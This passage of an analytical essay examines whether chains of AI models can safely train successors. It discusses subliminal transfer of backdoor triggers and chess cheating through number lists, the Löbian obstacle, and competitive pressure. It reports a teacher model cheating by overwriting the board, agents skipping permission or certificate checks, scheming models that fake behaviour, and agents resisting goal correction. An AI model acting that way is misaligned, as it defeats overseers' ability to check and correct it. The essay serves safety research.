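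This works because comparing two files bit by bit is trivial, whereas deciding whether two different programs always behave the same way is provably impossible in general. The test also requires A's parent, the compiler that produced it, to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. T only has to be able to compile the parent's source code, so it may be slow or lack features. It could even be malicious in other ways, as long as it doesn't interfere with this test. An attacker would have to corrupt both A and T to evade the test, and the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler proved formally that the method works under its stated assumptions. He then applied it to four compilers, including the large, widely used GCC and a small compiler with a planted flaw, which the test detected.

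A match proves only that the executable does what the source code specifies, and the source code may itself be bad. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added code for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. Wheeler's test would not normally catch that, because it finds differences between a compiler's source code and its executable. The test is useful because it lets people go back to reading source code, which they know how to do.

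Other programmers are trying to shrink the part that nobody can read. The operating system GNU Guix can rebuild itself from a small set of executables called a seed. GNU Mes, a simple compiler designed for this purpose, helped halve that seed, and its developers hope to eventually start from readable source code alone. To check Mes, volunteers compiled it on three systems with three versions of GCC, and later with an unrelated compiler, and got identical files every time. Wheeler welcomed this but noted that the three systems shared many components, so their matching results are weaker evidence than they look.

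### The same problem in a chain of models

A chain of AI systems has a part that corresponds to each part of a compiler chain.

| Compilers | AI systems |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, specification and training code |
| Executable | Weights |
| Old compiler | The model that writes training data or grades answers |
| Clean source code | Training data that reviewers have approved |
| Password flaw with a trigger | A model that misbehaves only in certain situations |
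| Independent compiler | A model from an unrelated lineage |

Thompson's attack would then correspond to a flaw in Agent N that reaches Agent N+1 through data that looks harmless. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that something like this can happen by accident, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy's preference for owls increased. When the second model came from a different family, such as a Qwen model learning from GPT-4.1, the preference didn't transfer.

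A toy model with invented values shows why the starting point might matter. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. The numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls depends on *a* alone. The developer makes a teacher that likes owls by raising *a* to 1, which also changes the numbers it writes from 0 to 1. A student with the same wiring and starting weights then trains to match those numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student ends up liking owls half as much as the teacher. In an unrelated model, the numbers might depend on *b* and a third weight, *c*. Matching the teacher's numbers would then leave *a* at 0.

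Real models have billions of weights, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation. The student can acquire a preference from its side effects only if teacher and student have the same internal links between the two.

### A backdoor that travels through numbers

Unlike a simple trait such as liking owls, Thompson's flaw had a trigger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could inherit a trigger as well. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 number lists that the teacher had written, which contained no names and no French. When a question contained a woman's name from the teachers' training, the teachers answered in French 95.5% of the time and the students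 23.5% of the time. The students never answered in French when the question contained a man's name or no name. They did so 20.2% of the time for women's names that the teacher had never trained on.

In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained only on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that didn't cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

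These results depended on favorable conditions. In the main French experiment and the chess experiment, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next item, which carry much more information than the finished lists. With the lists alone, the French trigger needed 4.5 million examples, and the student reached 17% before falling back to 8.5%. Dubiński and colleagues describe their findings as proof that such transfer can happen and say they don't know how much it matters in commercial training.

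The inherited flaw was also weaker than the original, unlike Thompson's. His compiler contained code that copied the flaw into each rebuild, so the hundredth was as corrupt as the first. The French students kept about a quarter of their teachers' tendency. If each later generation also kept a quarter, the rate would fall to about 6% and then 1.4%. Nobody has tested this over several generations. A flaw could last longer if something selected for it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that gets round a permission check, earns a high score for the task and stores the trick as a reusable skill. A successor trained on the agent's work might then learn the trick too. A scheming Agent N could select for a flaw deliberately, since it would choose much of its successor's data.

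### Does an unrelated model break the link?

Early results suggested that a student unrelated to its teacher is protected, just as a compiler built by T is. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen model to count letters, and a student from the same base improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8% after learning from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A Nemotron model, from another company, reached 9.5% after learning from a Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could learn to count letters when taught directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a liking for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

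Later work found exceptions. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They trained many students on number lists and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Typical rise among those students |
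|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither of these | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models. A shared starting point makes the transfer much stronger but isn't essential. The typical rise between unrelated models was tiny, though one student gained 61 points. Many of the strongest results came after training so long that it also damaged the student's language ability.

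When students learned from a teacher's probabilities, the preference passed between unrelated models about as well as between matched ones. It passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of this transfer probably came from students copying the higher probability that the teacher gave animal names, even in text about other things. When Tang and colleagues left the animal names out of the training signal, transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between two Pythia models of different sizes. A reviewer might have found the signal by examining the probabilities, but not by reading the text alone.

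Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments train a small add-on to the model, called LoRA, instead of adjusting all the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained every weight, but Tang and colleagues found it under full training in a small Pythia model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the wording around a question. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it saw the same introductory instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without it. They take this as a sign that the effect is fragile, but it also means that an auditor whose test uses slightly different wording could mistake an affected model for a normal one.

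### Where the comparison fails

Wheeler's test needs a process that gives the same result every time, and model training doesn't do that. Developers start from random weights and shuffle the data, and even rounding errors can differ between runs. They could hold some of these constant in a small experiment, but not easily in a run across thousands of chips. In the table above, changing only the order of the pretraining data cut the typical transfer from 35.3 points to 6.0, so two models trained on the same data can differ in ways that matter. Dubiński and colleagues repeated their French experiment three times, with a new teacher and student each time, and the students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

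Even perfectly repeatable training would not let developers check an AI model the way they can check a compiler. A compiler's source code determines what its output should be, bit for bit, while a specification for an AI model describes only roughly how it should behave, and countless different sets of weights could satisfy it. If one developer trained two excellent models with data from two different teachers, their weights would differ, and the difference would not indicate a hidden flaw in either. Training also has no equivalent of the second compilation, which removes the traces of the compiler used in the first. An independent compiler can be slow and still lead to the same final file, whereas a less capable teacher usually produces a less capable student.

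Auditors therefore have to compare how models behave, a difficult comparison that Wheeler's method avoids. This comparison is especially weak against triggers. If a trigger turns up in one request in a million, auditors who compare two models on 10,000 random requests have about a 1% chance of seeing it. The French flaw would be easy to find because women's names are common, but an attacker or a scheming model would choose a rarer trigger.

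Reading also helps less with models than with compilers. Once a compiler passes Wheeler's test, people can understand it by studying its source code. Nobody can read all of a large model's training data, and a list of numbers that carries a preference looks like any other list. In some Pythia experiments, much of the signal was how often each number appeared. The weights are even harder to interpret, though there has been a little progress. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified inherited traits without access to the student's training data, by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions in the base model that stand for particular words. This method might detect a fondness for owls, but no single word stands for behaving well until nobody is checking.

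### What an independent lineage could detect

A developer could still borrow the idea of a second source by training four small models to the same specification. Two would start from Agent N's base model and two from an unrelated one. In each pair, the developer would train one model on data that Agent N wrote or graded and the other on data that an unrelated model produced, then run the same tests on all four.

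| Which models show the bad behaviour | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Only the one with Agent N's base and Agent N's data | Hidden transfer that needs a shared starting point |
| Both with Agent N's base | The base model |
| Both with Agent N's data | Something in the data that any model can learn |
| All four | The specification, the tests or something else they share |

This would help with a problem that Gong and colleagues raise. Similar failures in several descendants don't prove that one model passed them to the others, because the failures may have a common cause. The developer would need several copies of each model to learn how much they vary by chance, and the results of Tang and colleagues mean the rows would not separate cleanly. The audit should also cover more than the traits people expect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick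 up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had, so a test for the teacher's trait alone could miss the effect.

The comparison would not reveal a flaw that both lineages have. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and sometimes from one another's output, so two of them may be no more independent than the systems that checked GNU Mes. Their human raters could also reward the same mistakes. All four models' tests could miss a rare trigger. If the unrelated model behaves differently, people still have to decide which model is wrong.

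The method is probably most useful early in a chain, when the developer can still choose an older or simpler model whose training data predates Agent N. That model can be less capable than Agent N, just as Wheeler's independent compiler can be slow, as long as it can produce usable data for the small models in the test. As Agent N's successors take over more of the work, the older model may no longer be able to write or grade the data they need. Any newer replacement would have to come from a developer that had not trained its own models on the chain's output.

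## Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

A proof of safety would be better than any of these tests because it would cover every possible request, including the one in a million that triggers a hidden flaw. Leike hopes that alignment research might eventually produce guarantees of this kind. In the early 2010s, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, studied a much simpler question, whether an agent that acts only on proofs could ever approve a successor that works the same way. They found that Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, was an obstacle.

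### Approving a successor without predicting it

An agent that could work out exactly what its successor would do in every situation would already be as capable as the successor. An agent building a more capable successor therefore has to judge it in general terms. In a paper that MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises, Benja Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and they call the reasoning it requires Vingean reflection. Yudkowsky's example, in GreaterWrong's *Vingean reflection*, is the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win.

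The usual model of a rational agent unrealistically assumes that the agent can foresee everything its successor might do. The agent lists the possible results of each action, weighs them by probability and picks the action with the best average. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) traces several problems like this one to the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model has to fit inside that world. Fallenstein and Soares used agents that rely on formal proofs because a proof can establish a general fact about a program without listing everything the program will do. They thought real AI systems were unlikely to act only on proofs, but knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

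### An agent that needs a proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors like itself, as one tile follows another across a floor. Their agent has a goal and a proof system T, a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action serves the goal. Building a successor is an action, so it also requires such a proof.

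Suppose Agent 0 controls a dam and must never let the reservoir overflow. It could hand the controls to Agent 1, which is faster and follows the same rule with the same T, but it first has to prove that this is safe. It might reason as follows.

1. Agent 1 acts only if T contains a proof that the action is safe.
2. If T contains a proof that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything Agent 1 does is safe.

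Agent 0 can establish the first line by studying Agent 1's program. It has to prove the second line using T itself, though that line looks obvious to anyone who trusts T.

### Löb's theorem

Let □φ mean "T contains a proof of φ", and let T ⊢ φ mean that T proves φ. Martin Löb showed that the following holds for any proof system of this kind that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

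In words, if T can prove that φ is true provided φ has a proof, then T can already prove φ.

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, built with the same trick as Thompson's self-copying program. Let ψ be the sentence "if T proves ψ, then φ", and suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T contains a proof of ψ, it also contains a proof that this proof exists. Combining the two gives a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
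2. Since T also proves □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ.
3. That is exactly what ψ means, so T has proved ψ.
4. T can therefore prove □ψ, and by line 2 it proves φ.

Now let φ be "opening the third gate tomorrow is safe". Agent 0 can use the second line of its argument for this action only if T can already prove φ. If opening the gate would flood the valley, T could prove that line only by also proving φ, which would be false. Agent 0 can therefore approve Agent 1 only by checking its actions one by one, which the Vingean principle rules out. This is the Löbian obstacle. Agent 0 can't conclude that Agent 1 is as safe as itself, even though people who trust T can see that it is.

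### Three generations

Agent 0 can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. Let T+1 be T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true, and let T+2 be T+1 plus an axiom that everything T+1 proves is true. If Agent 0 uses T+2, it can trust a successor's proofs in T+1. Neither system has an axiom that its own proofs are sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this.

| Agent | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
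|---|---|---|
| Agent 0 | T+2 | One that acts on proofs in T+1 |
| Agent 1 | T+1 | One that acts on proofs in T |
| Agent 2 | T | None that acts on proofs in T |

Agent 0 finds that Agent 1 acts only on proofs in T+1. Agent 0's extra axiom supplies the missing second line, so it hands over the dam. Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2. Agent 2 can run the dam, but if a faster computer arrives, it can't pass the controls to a program that reasons as it does. It could still install a timer that opens a gate at noon, because it can prove in advance that this one action is safe.

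A developer could start with T+100 and get a hundred hand-offs. Agent 0 could also use a system that trusts T+n for every whole number n and choose the number when it builds Agent 1, but the countdown would then begin. Each successor can still be faster and better informed than the last, and the axioms it loses would probably never matter for running a dam. The bootstrapping argument needs only a finite number of rounds, so a long countdown might be enough. The countdown is a bigger problem for an agent that edits itself constantly, because every edit uses up a level. It is also odd that agents meant to become better reasoners would trust less mathematics with each generation.

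### Partial ways round

Agent 0 could require only that Agent 1's actions be provably safe in T. The first line of its argument would then be enough. People who trust T lose nothing, but every later agent has to keep using T, so none can adopt a better way of reasoning.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof, to recover a version of the principle that whatever is provable is true. To do this, they had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it exists. They extended the method to systems that replace themselves, using an endless hierarchy of such sets. Roughly, a successor's proofs hold one level below its predecessor's, but no agent has to specify its own level, so every generation can follow the same rule.

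Christiano replaced proof with probability, which *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* presents as a new approach to the Löb problem. A system that reasons this way can have almost exact beliefs about its own beliefs without contradicting itself. Stuart Armstrong also observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that weighs probabilities could therefore approve a successor that reasons as it does. Whether it would give the successor the same goal depends on how it values the future.

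### When an agent keeps its goal

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would try to protect their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a proof for agents that judge every change by their present utility function, the rule that scores how good an outcome is. Adopting a new goal never scores higher under the present function, so the agent has no reason to switch. Jürgen Schmidhuber had reached a similar conclusion about his Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

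*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when this argument fails. Suppose a cleaning robot expects to clean 60 rooms. It could instead change its goal so that every room counts as clean, then do nothing and give itself a score of 100. The paper distinguishes three ways an agent might compare these futures.

| Type of agent | How it scores the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
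|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, but without foreseeing that it would behave differently | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it would stop cleaning | 60 | 0 |

The hedonistic robot changes its goal. The ignorant robot is indifferent to such a change and might make it by accident. Only the realistic robot reliably keeps its goal, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for realistic agents.

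"Harmless" here means that the agent won't abandon its goal. If the developers had chosen the wrong goal, a realistic agent would have the same reason to stop them from correcting it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can foresee the effects of a change, which is hard when the change produces something more capable than the agent.

### Trusting a later self

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) tried to prove similar results for agents that can't predict their later choices. In their definition, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the chance.

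Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance, with a response to every situation. Suppose one plan has a robot rewire itself to turn left at a junction, and another has it only pretend to rewire itself, then turn left anyway. If results depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the robot never gains by rewiring itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled everything in advance doesn't have to trust a later self, and no powerful agent could be built that way.

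An agent that decides each case as it comes up is more realistic, but it can have good reason to distrust itself. In an example from *Understanding Trust*, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and presses again, knowing that this is the second try. It receives $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its first press was red with probability p, pressing red is worth 5p dollars on average and pressing green is worth 10(1 − p), so red is better whenever p is above two-thirds. The agent can end up with $5 because it expected itself to press red, and it would have earned more by rewiring itself to press green. Two generations of AI with the same goal could fail to coordinate in the same way.

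The most developed theorem assumes that such traps don't arise. The agent doesn't know which actions it will take later, only that they will follow its own decision rule, as the Vingean principle requires. But it must be able to estimate the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unreviewed notes, relaxes the assumption by allowing some error in the estimate. The advantage the agent sees in modifying itself is then at most the size of that error. The error would still have to shrink to zero as the agent learned, and the notes don't show that it would.

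For a chain of successors, the biggest limitation is that the theorem covers only modifications that change a single response and that can't force further modifications, so it doesn't cover a successor that redesigns its own successor. Demski and colleagues expect to loosen this restriction, but not to remove it for agents that learn. The consequences of a permanent change never end, so no agent can observe them all and learn whether the change was good.

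### Is ordinary trust enough?

People trust doctors and business partners without proof, and mathematicians use arithmetic every day although Gödel showed that it can't prove its own consistency. So it seems excessive to require an AI system to prove that its successor is safe, and dropping that requirement removes the Löbian obstacle.

Without certainty, a proof can no longer cover an unlimited number of rounds, so safety again becomes an estimate whose errors can build up. A small risk in each generation may be tolerable over ten generations. But if an AI edits itself a billion times and any bad edit is fatal, the risk per edit must be below about one in 1.4 billion for the AI to have an even chance of surviving them all. Ordinary human judgement is far less reliable than that.

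If an agent needs a proof that its successor is safe and can't find one, it won't build the successor, which is frustrating but safe. An agent that only needs to be confident will build the successor if it overrates its own judgement, and it will probably overrate a successor that reasons the same way.

### What applies to trained models

The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply directly to today's models, because they don't act on proofs and their developers don't require proofs. In 2016, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent results, including Fallenstein and Kumar's work. Its technical advisers agreed that the research was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten years later, the leading companies build their models with deep learning, so the advisers' doubt looks justified.

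The goal-preservation theorems don't transfer cleanly to language models either, because they assume an agent with an explicit utility function, and nobody can identify one in these models. In Hao and Ho's experiments, a few short dialogues about the word "I" changed models' preferences about their successors, which is not how an agent with one fixed goal would be expected to behave. A proof about a model would also face the problem of definition that Carlsmith raised for proofs of honesty.

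The Vingean principle applies, since Agent N has to approve Agent N+1 without knowing what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could approve it without knowing its moves because they had written the search themselves. The developers of a language model can read the code that trains it, but that code doesn't show the finished model's goals. They have to infer those mostly from its behaviour, which a scheming model would fake.

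Researchers have built practical versions of Schmidhuber's idea by replacing the proof with a test score. Coding agents edit their own code, and the versions with the best scores produce the next ones. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that a version's score can be a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement, so they propose judging a version by its descendants. The result concerns ability, but the bootstrapping argument has the same weakness, since an AI that tests as aligned may not produce aligned successors. Judging an AI by its descendants means building them first, which is reasonable only when they can't do much harm.

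Self-editing can also undo checks that developers have already made. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, the agent's rule for approving actions stays in place while it considers a successor. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment with Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can edit both a working agent and its own editing procedure. The experimenters added benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority had vouched for. The editing agent then added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

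Proofs may be more useful for the ordinary software around a model. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no method can do this for every program. A developer could prove that the software enforcing a model's permissions never grants access outside a fixed list, without proving anything about the model's aims. The same software could then restrict every generation, as long as no agent in the chain could edit it.

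## Competition, time and the option of not starting

It takes time to prove anything about a successor, audit for planted flaws, repeat tests and run experiments to find a safe capability gap. A developer has to fit this work into its lead time, the time it can spend on safety before a rival reaches the same capability. If a company is 12 weeks ahead and spends three of them assessing Agent 1, it has nine left for all the later agents, unless its rivals slow down as well.

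### How competition weakens each step

A developer who is running out of lead time will be tempted to skip tests, starting with the slowest. These include repeating an audit after months of further training and asking outside experts to grade research that took an agent several weeks. They are also the tests most likely to show that good behaviour doesn't last. If 95 agents in 100 are sound, skipping a test will usually do no harm, and each time that happens the test will look less necessary.

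The developer can also run fewer assessments by replacing several modest steps with one large one. The newest trusted model then has to supervise a system further beyond its own ability. In one of the earlier invented cases, replacing four steps with one cut the chance of successful oversight from 33% to 9%.

Competition also affects what the AI systems work on. The same agents can study Agent N+1's honesty or make it more capable, and only the capability work keeps a rival behind. If a developer moves 1,000 agents from safety to capability research, no benchmark gets worse that week, but nobody will have worked out how to check the next system when it is ready.

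Rivals can copy each of these time savings. If two companies both cut three weeks of testing, neither gains a lead, and both know less about their next system.

### The tax on each generation

Greenblatt's "deference-goodness tax" is the effort of keeping successors trustworthy relative to the effort of capability work. A developer who knows how long the capability work takes can convert this tax into weeks. If the capability work for one generation takes six weeks of a company's research capacity, a 50% tax would add three weeks and a tenfold tax would add more than a year.

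Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chain needs six generations, the leading company is 12 weeks ahead, and its rivals do no extra safety work.

| Extra work per generation | Total for six generations | Effect on a 12-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks at first, halving each time | About 6 weeks | About 6 weeks left |
| 3 weeks every time | 18 weeks | Gone after the fourth generation |
| 3 weeks at first, one more each time | 33 weeks | Gone after the third generation |

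With a constant tax, the company is six weeks short. It could do two weeks of extra work per generation instead of three, or take four steps, each 50% larger. Either plan fits into 12 weeks but gives up some of the safety that the extra time was meant to provide.

In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt gives reasons to hope the tax will fall. He expects trustworthiness research to depend more on thinking, relative to computing power, than capability research does, so it should benefit more as AI labour becomes plentiful. He also thinks researchers will eventually find methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable. A poor first system would raise the tax, for example if the developer couldn't trust any single AI and had to have many check every result.

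Greenblatt adds that the AI systems could gain time by negotiating with foreign rivals, sabotaging them or arguing for new policies. They could also spread better alignment methods, so that other developers take fewer risks. In the constant case, gaining six weeks before the lead ran out would cover the shortfall. But this would involve AI systems in sabotage and politics while people still had little experience of relying on them.

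Greenblatt estimates a better than 90% chance of success, given a good hand-off and about a month of lead, but he puts a question mark after the figure and doesn't derive it. At three weeks per generation, a month would cover little more than one generation. His estimate therefore implies either a much smaller tax, about five days for each of six generations, or systems that quickly gain more time. It also leaves out the chance that the hand-off goes badly. If a developer had even odds of a good hand-off, and a bad one always ended in failure, the whole plan would have about a 45% chance of success.

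Time spent making the first system trustworthy uses up part of the same lead. A company with a 12-week lead could spend eight weeks preparing for the hand-off and leave four for afterwards, but Greenblatt expects that developers will have to guess the right split. He defends a rushed hand-off only as probably the best choice for a developer who can't get more time.

### Conitzer's game

How rushed a developer is depends on its rivals, who are making the same decision. Conitzer modelled this in November 2026 as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. It also causes expected damage, *r*, which both players suffer equally. Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so two starts do twice the damage.

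The table shows the result for one player. The other player's results follow the same pattern.

| Case | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
| r = 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| r = 3/4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| r = 3/2 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Risks don't add up | 1 − r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
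| r = 3/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the risks add up and r is 3/4, a player whose rival has started loses 0.5 by starting and 0.75 by holding back. If the rival holds back, the player gains 0.25 by starting and nothing by holding back. Starting is better either way, so both start and lose 0.5 each, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 1/4, both still start, but each ends up 0.5 better off than if neither had. When r is 3/2, starting leaves a player worse off whatever the other does, so a player who understood the risk would hold back without an agreement.

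In general, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, and two starts are worse than none when r is above 1/2, so the dilemma exists only when r is between 1/2 and 1. People who think the risk is much higher should see starting as a mistake even for the company that does it.

Conitzer then assumes that either every attempt at self-improvement ends in disaster or none does, and nobody knows which, so a second attempt adds no danger. When r is 3/2, a player should hold back if the other does, but should start if the other has started, because starting then brings benefits without adding risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone. In one, nobody starts, and in the other, both start and each loses 0.5.

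Conitzer compares competition between AI companies to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if the house is that flammable, one lit candle would burn all of it down. If one neighbour is lighting candles anyway, the other may as well do the same. Conitzer finds it odd that neighbours would get into this situation, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. He suggests that they got used to tiny, harmless candles and kept the habit when only large ones were on sale. Companies that pushed ahead with weaker AI may likewise expect one another to push ahead with self-improvement.

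The two games call for different agreements. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties. In a stag hunt, a player who is confident that the other will hold back wants to hold back too, so reliable information about rivals may be enough. Conitzer says Irving was among the people at his October event who rejected the prisoner's dilemma label. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between his own two assumptions about risk. By the same arithmetic, when r is 3/2, the game still has two equilibria as long as the second start adds less than two-thirds as much risk as the first.

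The model leaves out most of what distinguishes bootstrapping. It has equal players, one decision and a risk that everyone knows, whereas bootstrapping involves many smaller decisions whose risks people can only estimate. Each step may look minor. Conitzer notes that people could turn the gradual process into a clear decision by agreeing on a red line.

### The case for not starting now

Some critics think nobody should start the chain yet. They argue that companies plan to have AIs do alignment research because they don't expect to solve alignment themselves. The critics conclude that the problem is hard, though nobody knows how hard, and that the companies intend to solve it with an untried method when failure could kill everyone. Since people tend to underestimate unfamiliar problems and overrate untried methods, these critics reject the plan without needing to identify the step at which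 it would fail.

This is a good argument against confidence in the plan. It is a weaker argument that the plan would fail, because researchers who can't solve a problem today might solve it with a great deal of competent help. Developers can also try parts of the method safely, as Anthropic did when its agents worked on known faults in small models. But they can't safely practise aligning a system that is more capable than any person, which is what the plan is for.

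The same critics doubt that companies would use their AI labour as the plan requires. Companies already employ many skilled researchers and assign most of them to capabilities. When a company first has AI systems as good as its staff, its closest rival will probably be only a few months behind, so it will have the same reason as now to put capabilities first. Alignment could then fail even if it were fairly easy, because the leader would not pause long enough to do the work.

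One reply is that spending a small, constant share of AI labour on alignment might be enough. If a company's AI systems did 20 times as much work as its present staff, 5% of that work would equal the output of the whole staff. Capability research would still get 19 times as much labour as alignment, but it may run short of computing power sooner. Whether a constant share is enough depends on how much harder alignment gets from one generation to the next, which nobody knows.

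The evidence on whether companies keep such promises is mixed. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, then dissolved the team. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capability work. Both cases involve human staff, but the plan requires companies to make a similar choice about AI labour, which could do far more to extend their lead.

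### The reply that others will go ahead

The usual answer to these critics is that if careful developers stop, less careful ones will build the same systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build such systems first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

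Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or would notice if it couldn't. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But if a halt by everyone were completely safe, stopping would be the better choice whenever it had more than a 50% chance of persuading the others to stop too.

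The argument is therefore a reason against one company stopping alone, but not against rivals stopping together. It also depends on the company's own belief that it is safer than its rivals. If two rivals both believe this, at least one of them is wrong, and both will still go ahead.

Rival countries make a joint slowdown harder, but perhaps not impossible. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the American companies slowed down together, only their longer lead over Chinese models would matter. In the constant-tax illustration, 18 weeks of extra work would use up a 12-week lead over an American rival but not a six-month lead over a Chinese one.

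AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. The argument doesn't remove the need for an agreement with China, but it suggests that American companies could begin slowing down without one.

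### What developers did in 2026

In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead. A promise with that condition makes slower development depend on the company's lead, so it is weakest when competitors are close behind.

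In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the world lacks the tools for a deliberate slowdown and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

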